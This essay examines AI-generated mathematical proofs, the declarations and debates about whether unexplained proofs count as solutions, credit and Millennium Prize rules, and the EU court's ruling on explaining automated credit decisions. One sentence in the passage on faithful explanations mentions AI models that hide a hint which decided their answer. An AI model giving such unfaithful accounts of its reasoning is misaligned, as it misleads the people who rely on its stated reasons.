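The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A smaller group then spent eight months writing it. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of that group, recalls an unusual amount of debate "for such a short text". The declaration was published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and about 3,000 people had signed it by August, according to *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026).

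The group said that mathematicians expect a proof to provide both certainty and an understanding of why its conclusion is true. It made 23 recommendations, by Tao's count. It wants individual mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, look for earlier work that the AI system failed to cite, provide formal proofs where feasible, and take full responsibility for correctness. It also wants mathematical organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication, because press releases and blog posts cannot replace it.

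The declaration comes closest to requiring an explanation when it advises organisations on rigour. It suggests that their policies might include "requiring human descriptions of central arguments obtained by automated tools". But this is one of several options, alongside formal verification, and the declaration does not say how to treat a result that has only one of the two.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published a second declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao was one of them, although he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before (Howlett 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). The medallists wrote the declaration within a week, which Tao acknowledged left no time for the kind of consultation behind the Leiden Declaration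 (Cornelißen 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). A week later, the medallists' declaration had more than 7,000 signatures.

The medallists accept that AI models now solve important open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report from 第一财经, explains their reasoning. Whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new method or concept, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook. A company that pursues solved problems to advertise its models may skip all of this. The medallists also complain that companies announce some results too quickly to write them up properly, identify the new ideas or cite earlier work.

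Their declaration sets no specific rules. It does not say what a company should publish with a proof, or what mathematicians should do with a proof that arrives without an explanation.

### Answers and solutions

A day later, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) made a more precise argument in *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog. They deny that OpenAI had really solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

1. "Proof" has two meanings. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, share and use.
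2. The two used to come together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping the ideas behind it.
3. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.
4. A real solution needs both. Someone who has only a logical proof therefore has an answer but not a solution.

The distinction in the first step is sound, and others draw it too. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) separate a proof's formal correctness from its "epistemic value", meaning how well it can play the roles that proofs have in mathematics. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, draws on Yehuda Rav's 1999 argument that proofs contain methods, strategies and connections that the theorem leaves out. But intelligibility, unlike formal validity, has degrees and depends on the reader. The documented edition of the Riemann proof is more intelligible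 than the original 17 million lines, and it is hard to say how much more intelligible it would have to be before the answer became a solution.

The second step is less accurate as history, because the computer proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Robbins conjecture had already separated the two to some extent. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) defends a version of this step by ranking proofs on a staircase by how much of each proof a person has followed. In the four-colour proof, people devised the strategy and left the tedious part to the machine, so they still understood why the theorem was true. That describes the overall plan fairly, but not the list of configurations. It fits the Robbins conjecture less well, because the program found most of that argument. Such cases were rare enough for mathematicians to treat them as exceptions, but AI systems may make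 them common.

The Riemann release is a clear example of the third step. The proof about primitive sets is a clear counterexample, since its main idea can be explained in a paragraph. Gamburd gives a reason to expect more cases like the Riemann release. Training rewards a model when the proof checker accepts its proof, regardless of whether people can follow it. But a proof that nobody can explain in November may have a good exposition a year later, so the third step may often describe a temporary stage.

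Most of the disagreement is about step 4. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof with neither quality gets in the way of further work, citing Jaffe and Quinn's warning that a major insight with an incomplete proof can become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Other people can't safely rely on such a theorem and may get little credit for proving it properly. A certified theorem without an explanation causes less trouble, because people can build on it straight away, even if they can't yet use the method of its proof.

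In their later article about the Riemann hypothesis, De Toffoli and Duede add that proofs are special because they give "non-testimonial" reasons for belief. In principle, a reader can check a proof without trusting anyone. A Lean proof partly meets this standard, because anyone can repeat the check without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic, but they still have to trust the software. Only specialists could check an intelligible proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so for most people it would replace trust in software with trust in specialists.

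What remains of step 4 is partly a choice of words. Before OpenAI's announcement, Peter Sarnak imagined a future of knowing that important statements are "true (proven!) but not understanding why", as Gamburd quotes him. All three could agree on the facts even though Sarnak calls such statements proved and De Toffoli and Duede would call the problems unsolved. On De Toffoli and Duede's usage, the Riemann hypothesis would go from unsolved to solved when somebody explained its proof, even if the proof had not changed.

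Wording matters if a rule depends on it. De Toffoli and Duede point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, on its page about the Navier–Stokes problem, explains why it asks for a proof: "Because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding."

### Three people who disagreed

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, and Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. Both agree with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding.

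Nguyen argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed. Mathematicians began with geometric constructions and later adopted symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, so building on verified machine proofs would extend an existing habit.

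This last point is a strong argument against delaying belief. The historical comparison is less convincing because, although no individual may have absorbed the whole classification, a person wrote each part and others could ask that person about it. Nobody can yet answer such questions about every part of the Riemann proof. Nguyen also compares AI proofs with satellite navigation, which lets us find our position without any expertise, but engineers know how satellite navigation works. It is also odd for Nguyen to call understanding "in some sense, a luxury" after describing it as the true value of mathematics in the same reply.

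Doğan asks why we should assume that AI systems will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them. The evidence so far is mixed. Claude produced a clearer version of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and helped to write the readable edition of the Riemann proof, but Moshkovitz still saw a need to explain the Unique Games proof to other specialists. If AI systems do become good at explaining proofs, requiring an explanation will add little work for companies, since their models could supply one with each proof. Somebody would still have to check that the explanation matched the proof.

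Doğan also thinks mathematicians should look at their own institutions. Universities count papers and journals compete for results, so it would be strange to reward output for decades and then "blame machines" for producing it efficiently. He considers the declaration a missed chance to change what the profession rewards.

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the letter, including that there is a crisis. But the letter presents understanding as the goal and problem-solving as the means, and Gowers has long held that mathematicians vary in this. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament is wrong.

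He also gives an example of understanding that no explanation could have supplied. At about age 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found by experiment that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, 1 × 2 × … × n. He did not prove Fermat's theorem, but when he later studied polynomials, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

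The medallists also emphasise this benefit of working on a problem, but making proofs wait for explanations would not protect it. Waiting helps a proof's readers. People working on the problem would still lose the chance to learn from the attempt, because either way they find out that it is settled.

### What waiting would cost

Neither declaration includes an instruction to wait for an explanation before using a theorem. But if an unexplained proof does not solve the problem, mathematicians might reasonably ask whether they should wait. The most obvious drawback is that known truths would go unused.

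A test for prime numbers shows how this could happen. The test is a quick calculation with a large number n and a smaller number a, which a prime n passes for every a. If n isn't prime, it fails for some values of a, but we might have to search for one. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that the generalised Riemann hypothesis would limit the search, and later work reduced the limit to 2(log n)². If the hypothesis is true, we need at most about 106,000 of these calculations to find out whether a 100-digit number is prime.

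Until November 2026 that conclusion depended on an unproved hypothesis. The hypothesis has now been proved, and nobody needs to know why it is true to rely on the test. A slower test, from 2002, never needed the hypothesis. Many other results in number theory that depended on the hypothesis are now theorems too.

The wait might also never end. If Heule and Kullmann are right that the exact limit for the Pythagorean triples has no short explanation, a strict rule requiring one before acceptance would permanently exclude a theorem that people have checked more thoroughly than most.

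Waiting makes even less sense for a simple counterexample. In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) recalls that in July 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an important problem in algebraic geometry. The conjecture says, roughly, that if we can undo a polynomial map near every point, then a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere. Alpöge posted a short counterexample on social media without explanation. To check it, we multiply out some polynomials and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. Anyone who had done this calculation could hardly doubt the result just because nobody had explained how such a map was possible. Other people published attempts to explain it soon afterwards.

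The explanations of the Riemann proof also came after its acceptance, and probably because of it. Rubinstein began his guide, and Sernau's group shortened the code, after they knew the theorem was proved. Few specialists would spend weeks on an argument that draws on so many fields if it might turn out to be wrong.

This matters for the more radical view that even a sound AI proof has value only through the work it prompts in people. The medallists come close to this view. According to 第一财经, they hold that an AI system's ideas cannot really come alive unless mathematicians develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject. Gamburd recounts that in 2022 the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh similarly compared machines that might discover mathematics beyond our comprehension to a tree falling in an unpopulated forest, because he was concerned only with the effect on people.

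The test for primes suggests that this view is too strong, since a correct theorem can be useful to people who never think about its proof. The view is more plausible for theorems without such uses. But even someone who holds it has a reason to accept sound proofs early, because acceptance gets other people to work on them. The view is a stronger objection to releasing hundreds of proofs in a day, as OpenAI did in October, because specialists have time to study only a few.

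Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could tell a mathematician whether any properly stated conjecture was true. Rav thought this would be disastrous for mathematics, because mathematicians get new ideas from looking for proofs. But a Lean proof is more useful than PYTHIAGORA's verdict because it contains the whole argument, so people can find the methods in it, even if that takes a long time.

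### Belief and publication

Belief in a theorem should depend on the evidence that it is true. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, people checked the formal statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof, an explanation would add very little to that evidence. It could add more for a theorem whose statement relies on thousands of lines of definitions, such as the classification of finite simple groups, because specialists who study the argument may notice a wrong definition. It makes sense to delay acceptance of such a theorem until people have studied the definitions, which they can do without an explanation of the proof.

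Journals have more reason to ask for an explanation, because their readers want to learn from what they publish. According to the Leiden Declaration, many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing the use of AI. In August, Boldt criticized the profession's recommendations as too weak because they did not require authors to provide a formal proof or publish their instructions to the AI system. Boldt would require both, along with an explanation written by a person.

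One reason for the last requirement is that several referees in the second round of First Proof complained, as Tao did, that AI-written proofs give too much space to routine steps and too little to new ones. Boldt also argues that authors must understand all of a proof because they must take full responsibility for it.

The argument from responsibility is weaker when there is a formal proof. Alpöge could vouch for the correctness of the Riemann proof without having mastered it, because he could point to the checks. But a formal proof does not make up for poor exposition, so Boldt's first reason still applies.

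People who publish AI-assisted results might find these requirements unfair, since other authors don't face them. Boldt replies that these authors have done substantially less work and should therefore meet a higher standard, and that referees need protection from many quickly produced papers. The second answer is better, because journals don't normally judge a proof by how long it took to find, but a clear explanation saves a referee's time however the author found the proof.

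A journal that insists on an explanation does little harm if the proof is already public, because other people can check the theorem and use it while the author or someone else works out how to explain it. Requiring authors to keep a proof private until they could explain it would do much more harm. Under that rule, Alpöge would have had to hold back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while he learned the mathematics behind it.

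The instructions given to the AI system offer a different kind of explanation, because they help show how it found the proof. In July 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks, along with its two-page prompt. The prompt told several agents to try different approaches independently and others to look for mistakes in their work. Boldt praises this openness and worries that prompting could otherwise become a secret art, as solving cubic equations was in the sixteenth century.

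### Credit and prizes

Gamburd observes that publishing a paper used to do three things at once: announce a result, identify its contributors, and show that they understood it. The author of a proof could therefore take credit for both finding and explaining it. With an AI proof, one person may do the finding and another the explaining.

If credit for a proof had to wait for an explanation, the people who found the proof would go unrewarded for a real achievement. But if they received all the credit at once, others would have little reason to spend months explaining the proof. Thurston thought a shortage of credit had helped drive people away from foliations. Finding a proof and explaining it should earn separate credit.

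Credit for finding a proof is hard to divide without knowing where its ideas came from. Gamburd writes that OpenAI's system assembled its Navier–Stokes strategy from a human research programme. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing, by hand, similar solutions to simpler equations. A computer check does not reveal this earlier work, and even a clear explanation of why the theorem is true might not mention it. A full judgement about credit therefore has to wait until the proof's history is known, even when nobody doubts the theorem.

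The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prizes for the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems, already makes everyone wait. Its current rules date from 2018 and appear in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). The institute can award a prize only if:

- a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, has published the solution;
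- at least two years have passed since then;
- the solution has achieved "general acceptance in the global mathematics community";
- it answers the question in the official description of the problem.

A committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, must then examine the solution.

To judge general acceptance, the institute may consider how many publications by independent researchers discuss the solution, how good they are, and how much attention the solution gets at conferences. The criteria do not use the word "understanding", but mathematicians can hardly write good papers about a proof without understanding at least part of it. The rules also allow the institute to consider any other sign of consensus, so it could in theory count a theorem as generally accepted if everybody believes it because Lean has checked it.

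The Clay Mathematics Institute does not seem to intend this. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), issued on the day of the medallists' declaration, said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the institute's own process "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but described "rigorous human understanding" as something required that mathematicians had yet to reach. The update also said that the principles behind the rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance "that flows from understanding".

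So for prizes, the institute in effect agrees with De Toffoli and Duede. Waiting also does the least harm here, since anyone can use the theorem while the institute deliberates. The only Millennium Prize so far was for the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman put his proof online in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In between, several groups of mathematicians wrote long accounts that filled in the details.

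Perelman turned the money down, partly because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose earlier work he considered important to the proof. Under the current rules, the institute can add someone who did earlier work to an award, and it will give special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on somebody else's published insights. OpenAI has said it will not seek the Navier–Stokes prize, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). For the Riemann hypothesis, the two-year wait has not begun, because no journal has published the proof. If one published it in January 2027, the institute could not award the prize before January 2029.

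## What the EU's top court says an explanation must contain

When a computer refuses someone a contract, that person may not know whether it made a mistake. They gain nothing by waiting for an explanation, whereas people can use the Riemann hypothesis while they wait for someone to explain its proof. EU law gives people refused in this way a right to an explanation, and on 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what it must contain.

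### A refused phone contract

An Austrian customer, called CK in court papers, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK only that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards her score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from this how the company had predicted her behaviour, according to the judgment's account, quoted by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch.

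The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that that decision was final but left open what the company had to do in practice. When CK tried to enforce it, the Administrative Court in Vienna referred this question to the CJEU and also asked how far a company may withhold information to protect a trade secret. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain automated profiling ‘procedures’* (Newman, 2025) reports that EU judges had never had to resolve this conflict before.

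Dun & Bradstreet supplied the assessment, but the phone company turned CK down. The CJEU had ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023 in *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. Without that ruling, CK might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the company that refuses a customer may not know how the agency calculated the score.

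### What the company must tell her

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU derives the content of the explanation from its purpose. CK needs to be able to check that the data about her are correct and that the company used them lawfully. Above all, she needs to be able to state her view and contest the decision. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" (English wording quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*) in a way that lets CK understand which of her personal data it used, and how.

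The court ruled that a company can't comply simply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The company also can't refuse to explain on the grounds that the process is complicated. For a credit profile like CK's, the court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

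An invented scoring rule shows why this might help. Suppose a company awards up to 100 points each for a customer's age, address and time in the same job, and accepts anyone with at least 180. A customer who gets 70 for age, 20 for address and 80 for time in the job has 170 points and is rejected. She can't work out what went wrong from the fact that the three items count equally. If she learns that an address worth 30 points would have been enough, she may check the address on file and notice that she moved out years ago.

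If a company thinks that a proper explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

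### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, describes as the only right the Act gives to people affected by AI decisions. The current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

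The systems in question are those in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the annex includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, but it fills a gap in the GDPR by also covering decisions that people make with the help of AI. If a bank employee weighs a credit score against other evidence before refusing a loan, for example, the GDPR right probably doesn't apply. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed this gap by preventing companies from avoiding the GDPR just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86 may have little practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.

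It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems. The amending law (Council of the EU, 2026) leaves Article 86 unchanged. The chapter containing Article 86 also keeps its original starting date of 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk now start only on 2 December 2027.

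Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which suggests that people can already rely on the article. But a system is high-risk only because of one of the postponed rules, which suggests that they have to wait. Even after December 2027, the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly, according to the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

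For now, customers like CK have to rely mainly on the GDPR. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR too. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act took effect.

### A list of steps

The CJEU's objection to a full description of every step would also apply to the original 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. They contain everything, but a reader can't pick out what matters. Those lines still prove the theorem, whereas a complete record of CK's assessment would show at most that the program had applied the company's formula correctly to the company's data. The formula might be poor, or the data might be about somebody else.

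No other certificate could settle CK's case either. If a company gives a customer a 70% chance of paying her bills, the figure could be reasonable whether she pays or not. We can test the scores as a group by checking whether about 700 of 1,000 customers with that score pay, but this doesn't show whether the company treated any one of them correctly. And a customer who never gets a contract can't show that she would have paid. An explanation matters more for a credit score than for a theorem because it may be the only way the person affected can find a mistake.

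### What would have changed the result

Asking how different data would have changed a score is like asking where a proof uses its assumptions. The theorem about acquaintances fails for five people instead of six, which shows that it depends on the number of people. In the same way, the 30-point effect of the customer's address shows that the score depends on the address.

The comparison is easier to make for a credit score, because the company can change one item and run the program again. Removing an assumption from a proof usually shows only that this proof needs it, and the theorem might still hold for another reason. To show that the theorem itself needs the assumption, we have to find an exception, such as the five people at the round table.

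But a company can rerun its program without learning why the score changes, so the court's suggestion could produce something few mathematicians would call an explanation.

It may still be enough for CK, because the court judges an explanation by what it allows her to do. Avigad's account of understanding leaves open which abilities matter and to whom, but the law specifies both. An explanation must enable the person affected to check the data and contest the decision. Researchers could test whether an explanation does this by putting a wrong address or income into some people's files and counting how many of them notice.

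### An explanation of this decision

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. An explanation of a theorem can be excellent without describing how anyone found the proof, and a better proof can replace the original. A credit company, however, must explain how it actually produced the score. If it gave CK a sensible reason that had played no part in her score, she would contest the wrong thing. AI models that don't mention a hint that decided their answer would also fail this requirement, even if their stated reasons were sensible.

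CK could also accept that the company had calculated her score correctly but argue, for instance, that her address should not count at all. An explanation of a credit score may give the customer her best argument against it, whereas an explanation of a theorem shows readers why the conclusion follows from assumptions they rarely have reason to dispute. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for businesses from Austria's Sozialministerium, points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

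An unexplained theorem may disappoint mathematicians, but it doesn't wrong anybody. A company can wrong other researchers by using their ideas without credit, but explaining why the theorem is true would not remedy that. Mathematicians can therefore wait years for an explanation. CK had already waited more than five years after the Austrian ruling of 2019 when the CJEU answered, and the Vienna court still had to apply that answer to her case.

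### Objections to the ruling

The ruling is clearer about which explanations fail than about which are adequate, and lawyers have summarised it differently. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) says that companies must provide detailed information on the data and formulas. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, finds no general duty to disclose the algorithm. The Swiss commentary CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* agrees with Helbing, and the "must not" in its machine-translated title presumably means "need not". The second reading fits the judgment better, since a formula alone is not enough and the court describes other ways to comply. But the ruling does not prevent a company from adding the formula, which could help a customer who can afford an expert.

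The court's standard is vague, but a more detailed one might suit one kind of scoring system and not another. National courts can still ask whether the customer is able to check and contest the decision.

A more serious difficulty is that some systems may have no explanation that is both short and accurate. In a few sentences, Gross and colleagues could only approximately describe how a tiny network picks the largest of four numbers. Commercial scoring systems may be far more complicated, and the CJEU doesn't accept complexity as an excuse. The suggestion about different data partly answers this, because a company can test exactly how changing one customer's data affects the result, even if nobody can summarise the whole system. If the company also has to state general principles but can't do so accurately, it may have to use a simpler system. That seems a fair requirement for a company that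 refuses people contracts automatically, though a simpler system might make more mistakes.

The suggestion has its own weakness, because more than one change would usually have helped. In the invented example, ten more points for time in the job would also have been enough. If the company mentions only that, its explanation is true but gives the customer no reason to look at her address. A national court could deal with this by requiring the company to cover every item that made a substantial difference.

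The CJEU has since given companies some protection against people who request information only to create a dispute. In March 2026 it ruled that a company may refuse a request made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access*. This should not affect someone like CK, who wanted to know why she was refused a phone contract.

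Anyone with a suitable computer can recheck the formal Riemann proof, but under the trade secrets procedure a customer may have to accept an explanation without seeing the algorithm behind it. Helbing thinks the ruling favours data protection in principle, and it is certainly better for customers than the Austrian rule. A judge or authority that receives the algorithm could compare it with the explanation, much as Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean files, though a court would probably need to appoint an expert to do this.
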